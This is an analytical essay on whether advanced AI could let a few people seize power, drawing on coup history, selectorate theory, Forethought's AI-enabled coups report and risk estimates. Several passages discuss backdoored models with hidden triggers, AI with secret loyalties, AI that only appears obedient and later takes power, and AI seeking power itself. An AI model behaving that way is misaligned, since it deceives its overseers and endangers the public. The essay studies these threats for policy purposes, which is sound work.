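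Restricting a rival's access to chips while talking to it about safety can make sense. If the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a country may want protection in case the other side does not hold back. But the same restrictions would suit a government that wanted to win and used the talks to look responsible. The two governments could start to show which motive is behind the restrictions by allowing some mutual verification. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would help each country examine its own models but would not reveal what the other was training.

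## Whether AI would let a few people seize control

Every leader described so far has needed other people. Yoon Suk Yeol needed soldiers to hold the parliament building, and OpenAI's old board lost its authority once the staff sided with Sam Altman. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could free leaders from this dependence. Their argument has six steps:

1. Rulers have needed the cooperation of many people.
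2. AI could do the work of those people.
3. Only a few people would direct that AI.
4. At least one of them would try to seize power.
5. The courts, voters, officials and rivals who might stop the attempt would fail.
6. The people making the attempt would accept the added danger of war, or of losing control to the AI itself.

The conclusion depends on all six steps being true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 26% chance that all six are true. At 60% each, that chance is under 5%. Two people who differ moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

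### Why rulers have needed other people

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who have "nothing to support them but opinion". He added that an Egyptian sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to win over the soldiers he used to do it.

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, turned this observation into a theory. A ruler's winning coalition is the people whose support he needs to stay in power. He draws it from the selectorate, everyone with a say in choosing the leader. A military ruler may need a few dozen officers, while an elected president needs roughly half the voters.

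A simplified version of the theory shows what support costs. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and pays every member of his coalition the same reward each year. A rival can offer his first backers the whole 100, but he will later pick a new coalition from the selectorate. A backer's chance of a place in it equals s, the coalition's share of the selectorate. If people value next year's reward at 90% of this year's, the ruler has to pay his coalition a total of

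100 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × s).

| Share of the selectorate the ruler needs | What he pays his coalition | What he has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 18 | 82 |
| 90% | 53 | 47 |

A ruler can pay supporters less when they are easy to replace, because anyone who deserts will probably miss out on later rewards. The size of the ruler's coalition also affects everyone outside it. A sum that would make fifty officers rich is almost nothing when split among millions of voters, so a ruler with a large coalition does better to spend the money on roads and schools.

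In this example the ruler always pays at least 10, however few supporters he needs, because each of them could still desert him. He would not have to pay a machine if no rival's offer could change what it did.

Hume may have exaggerated how much cooperation a ruler needs. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that most soldiers in a coup want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters who look certain to win may therefore succeed with very few troops, if the rest stay in barracks. But they still need those few troops to obey. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed on its third day.

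### Replacing soldiers, officials and taxpayers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what would happen if machines took over this work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can run robots able to do a soldier's job. They stress that this is far beyond the AI of 2025. They calculate that if such AI were as efficient as a human brain, a company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers.

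A state would also depend less on its taxpayers. In *These Parchment Barriers*, a post for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team that gives only his own views, Dean points out that governments might collect revenue from data centres instead of from people's work. If people's work and spending supply 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike that halves this income costs the government 40% of its revenue. If they supply only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%.

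Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect all this to happen slowly, if it happens at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread only as fast as organisations can change, as earlier technologies did. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of jobs to involve mainly supervising AI. If they are right, a ruler who automated his army would need the cooperation of a large new group of people to supervise it.

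Their argument is convincing for hospitals and insurance companies, which adopt a tool when it does the job better. It is weaker for a ruler who fears his own generals. Saddam Hussein went back to methods that made his army worse at fighting because they made it less of a threat to him. A ruler like that might buy robot soldiers that fought badly, as long as they obeyed. An adviser that was able but could not change sides would also spare him the problem Egorov and Sonin described, that able advisers are dangerous.

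A ruler with an automated army would still need people to supply electricity, repair the robots and maintain the software. Suppose he replaces 200,000 soldiers with machines that 2,000 technicians look after. He has far fewer people to satisfy, but a few dozen of those technicians might be able to disable the whole force. Until AI can do their work too, as Forethought expects it eventually will, an automated army could make its ruler more vulnerable to a small group of specialists.

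### Who would give the orders

Machines that replaced soldiers and officials would be much less dangerous if they answered to many people. Forethought describes three ways they could end up serving only a few.

AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. This could happen even if no one was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. But because the loyalty is open, legislators, judges and journalists can object before anyone deploys the robots.

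AI could instead have a secret loyalty, pretending to serve the public while working for one person. The head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this, particularly if AI has already replaced the engineers who might have noticed. If AI also builds its successors, the loyalty could pass down to them and eventually reach systems the company sells to the army.

Researchers have shown that parts of this are possible. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. In 2025 other Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, failed.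 Inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance if a company gives them that access. But these models were less able to hide things than the AI in Forethought's scenarios, and nobody at the company was trying to obstruct the search.

The remaining possibility is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. No company now earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career advice group 80,000 Hours. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company might still outgrow its government. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. If AI starts to do AI research, the same gap could mean a far larger difference in ability. If research ran ten times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old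 pace. The police and army might then depend on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI.

Competitors could catch up by copying published ideas, hiring staff or stealing the model, and faster research would still require chips and experiments that take time. A short lead is also not enough for extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, because other people must be unable to contest or reverse the result. The leader would have to turn a temporary advantage into weapons or political control before it disappeared. If a company tried this, its government could send police to its data centres, and in 2026 Anthropic could not keep its terms in a dispute with one government department.

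### Heads of government have the easiest route

In most states, one leader already commands the security forces, and officials usually assume that his orders are legitimate, so he does not need to build an army of his own. Other people who want power therefore have good reason to work through him. The head of an AI company would probably find it easier to win a president's trust than to defeat the state, and an AI that wanted power for itself might also try to win that trust. China's leader would find it even easier to seize control than an American president would, since courts and elections hardly constrain him.

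People who could seize power would not necessarily try, but the danger grows with the number of people able to. If ten leaders each had a 3% chance of making an attempt, and decided independently, there would be a 26% chance that at least one tried. Nobody knows the real figure for any leader. In laboratory experiments, about two-fifths of people paid a little for power over strangers, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how many would overthrow a constitution.

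A rapid change in AI could make a cautious leader reckless. He might fear that a foreign government, a domestic rival or the AI itself was about to take control. He might also think it irresponsible to hand such powerful systems to his successor, or dangerous to be out of office once his successor had them. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders who expected to lose office violently were more inclined to start conflicts. A rapid change in AI could give even the president of a stable democracy the same fear.

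A president normally shows restraint because he expects to face the voters again, or to live under a government run by people he has mistreated. Neither prospect will restrain him much if he thinks that whoever controls AI next year will stay in control.

Emergencies don't always have this effect. Britain postponed its general election throughout the Second World War, and Winston Churchill's government had sweeping powers over people and property. When the country voted in July 1945, Churchill lost and left office. But he expected ordinary politics to resume after the war and knew he could return to office, as he did in 1951.

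Forethought adds that a leader may consider seizing power only when he sees a clear opportunity. If so, safeguards also reduce the number of attempts. By the same reasoning, a leader with no plan to become a dictator could accept one emergency power after another, each for a plausible reason, and then find that no one could remove him.

### Whether the usual checks would work

In January 1933, Adolf Hitler became Germany's chancellor by legal appointment. Four weeks later, after a fire in the parliament building, the president signed a decree suspending basic civil liberties. In March, parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. Hitler had thousands of violent followers, but because he already led the government, he did not need to send the army against it.

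A leader who takes power this way needs people to obey routine orders more than he needs them to join a plot. An official given an order that may be illegal can resign, refuse or obey. If he alone refuses, he may lose his career and change nothing, so he has a strong reason to wait for someone else to refuse first. If every official waits, the leader succeeds without persuading any of them.

Checks also take time. An American president faces congressional elections every two years, and a contested order can spend months in the courts. If AI changed the balance of power within six months, a judge who ruled against the president could have no way to enforce the ruling. Some checks are faster. South Korea's legislators voted down martial law within hours, but they were able to vote partly because many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly.

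The historical record is more reassuring about rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy fell between 1950 and 1990 in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, just before its last military coup. This is good evidence about countries that rely on human soldiers and civil servants, but it may not apply where AI replaces them. The cases are also less independent than they appear, since most of these countries had similar institutions and many were allies. And Turkey was well above that income level when its elected president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, weakened its courts and press.

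AI could also help people hold leaders to account. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with the politician's past statements. Few people now have the time or expertise to do this themselves. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accept that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but argue that activists also use it to organise and that it makes corruption much harder for autocrats to hide.

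These benefits are real, and they arrive sooner than robot armies. But exposing a ruler's lies or thefts harms him only if people can then vote him out, prosecute him or go on strike. Better information would be most useful before AI replaces the people whose cooperation he needs.

An AI that refused illegal orders would be a more direct check. A machine trained to follow the law would not obey out of fear or a wish for promotion, as a human soldier may. Both Forethought and Cotra recommend training AI this way, which could make a coup harder than it is now. But it is hard to decide who should tell the machine what the law is. A president can plausibly claim that the army's robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as its soldiers do, and a court may not settle the question until the robots are already in use.

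### Accepting the danger of war or of a disloyal machine

A leader who relied on AI to seize power would face two large risks besides the usual risk of failure and prison. Foreign governments might attack before the leader became too strong, and the AI might have aims of its own.

The break-even formula suggests why he might go ahead. A bigger prize and a dangerous rival each raise the risk that a secure ruler will accept, and a contest over advanced AI could plausibly produce both at once. Suppose AI seemed likely to make his rule permanent, which raised the value of control to him from 100 to 160, and he thought a rival was about to use it for the same purpose, which cut the value of his present position from 80 to 40. With these invented values, the highest risk he would accept would rise from 20% to 75%.

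The danger of war would extend beyond the country where the coup took place. Forethought warns that if AI made one country extremely dominant, the leader of a coup there might in effect be able to rule the rest of the world. Other governments would have a reason to attack first, as in a race between states, but the coup leader might believe they would not dare, or that he could finish before they noticed.

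Forethought thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that obviously has its own aims. But they might well use AI that only appeared obedient, and such a coup could succeed until the AI took power from them.

Suppose a ruler believes that a coup carries a 10% risk of breakdown, but overlooks a 30% chance that his AI is secretly disloyal. The true risk is 37%, well above the secure ruler's limit of 20%. If he went ahead, it would be because he misjudged the risk, not because he was willing to gamble with everyone's future.

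A leader who took this possibility seriously would want independent experts to inspect his AI. Those experts could discover the plot, so he would have to trust them as well. Doubts about AI's trustworthiness may therefore protect the public for a time, because anyone who wants to use it for a coup would have to involve more people. A reliable method of making AI obedient would remove that protection.

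### Putting a number on the risk

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post linked to Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. More than half of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

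The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 70% chance of being solved if it does, would lower the estimate to about 13%. The lower figure excludes any chance that a few people would take control in other circumstances, such as by using less advanced AI.

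These numbers are rough. The author gives wide ranges and says they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make the author's opinions consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence for them. The ranking of the routes deserves more confidence than the total because it rests on the easily checked fact that governments have armies and AI companies do not.

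Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. Its members estimate a 10–30% chance that misaligned AI will cause human extinction, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). They also warn that if AI does what people want, one person or a handful could control the world's only army of superintelligent systems.

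These figures describe different dangers, so neither confirms the other, but a rough calculation can compare them. If the chance of extinction from AI is 20%, and nonplus's 23% applies to the remaining 80%, the chance that a few people take control is about 18%. On these numbers, someone worried about one danger should be about as worried about the other. The 18% is probably too high, since AI could also escape control without killing everyone.

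Kokotajlo also told a podcast that he had polled an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, by a show of hands. They typically expected that the first company to fully automate its AI research would be about three months ahead of its competitors, and would give up only about a third of that lead to develop AI more safely. A show of hands is a crude survey, and people may have copied their neighbours. But if the audience was right, the leading company would spend about one month on the extra safety work that would help it find out whether its AI was trustworthy.

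### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control of their society without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes able to fill these roles better and more cheaply than people can, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

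Competition pushes companies and governments to replace workers with AI. A company that keeps human staff out of kindness may lose business to one that does not, and a government that protects its workers may fall behind its neighbours. Each change makes the next one harder to resist. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing their staff can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect the remaining jobs and persuade the public that such laws are unnecessary.

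On this account even the elite may lose control, because ministers and company heads will face the same pressure to let AI make their decisions. A chief executive who overruled an AI with better information would cost his shareholders money, and they could replace him. If he deferred to it, he would keep his title and salary but decide very little. This suggests that competition could overcome elites' desire for control as well as their concern for everyone else.

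In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. A government funded by oil revenue does not need an educated, productive population, so it has less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to neglect people for the same reason. They want technologists to build tools that make ordinary workers more valuable instead of replacing them.

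Evidence on how oil affects democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway had a well-established democracy before it discovered oil, and it has used the money to pay for public services and pensions. The comparison between oil and AI therefore supports a warning about countries with weak institutions more than a prediction about all countries. The comparison is also limited because the oil industry employs few people but doesn't put everyone else out of work. Norwegians could still strike, whereas people who had lost their jobs to AI would have to rely on their votes.

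Elections might not stop a few people from seizing control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and people happily vote for whoever offers them the most, because everyone is getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. This would be hard to recognise as a seizure of power, because there would be no coup or cancelled election.

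The weak point in these accounts is that people would see much of the change coming. When the first large groups of workers lost their jobs, people would still have votes and property, which they could use to tax AI companies or buy shares in them. AI that served its users faithfully could also warn them that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may fail to coordinate, because pressure on the economy spreads to politics and culture. The Dutch towns faced a smaller version of this problem when they saw their republic decaying and each waited for the others to pay.

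### Rivals who would rather nobody won

Powerful people have a selfish reason to prevent a takeover, since most of them would not be in charge afterwards. A general, a senator or a company head might value his present position at 80, ruling alone at 100, and living under someone else's absolute rule at 10. If ten such people had an equal chance of winning a contest for control, the contest would be worth only 19 to each. Each would need to be about 78% sure of winning to prefer the contest to his present position.

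They should therefore be able to agree on strong safeguards while nobody knows who would win. Forethought makes a similar argument and recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Agreement would be much harder once one person was clearly ahead, because he would have no reason to sign and his associates might rather join his coalition than fight him.

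In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, and that this prospect should deter it. Such deterrence works only if the rivals notice in time and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. It also does little for citizens whose ruler uses AI only to control them, because other governments have rarely risked a war to remove a dictator who did not attack other countries.

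Some safety measures would make a takeover easier. If advanced AI helped people make weapons of mass destruction cheaply, a government might have to restrict who could use it, and would need surveillance and force to do so. Some people would go further and put all advanced AI into one national or international project, because it would not have to cut corners on safety to beat a competitor. But whoever captured that project would face no rival with comparable AI. Forethought advises governments to avoid such a project unless they need it to reduce other risks.

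Narayanan and Kapoor think the case for restricting AI is weak. They would rather make hospitals, computer networks and elections better able to withstand misuse, because limiting AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on the same systems. This advice works if defenders have time to adapt, but it would be much less useful against a weapon that could kill millions of people before anyone had prepared for it.

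Cotra would like to prevent any one AI company from getting far ahead, but she notes that a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. The same conflict appears in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team with a clear lead can take more precautions.

She therefore favours two rules that do not depend on the companies being equal. A company would have to sell outsiders any model it used itself, and train its models to obey the law instead of its chief executive. The first rule would give rivals and governments access to the same AI, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Both rules would need an outside body to check that companies complied. If the president appointed its members, they would find it easier to restrain a company than to restrain him.
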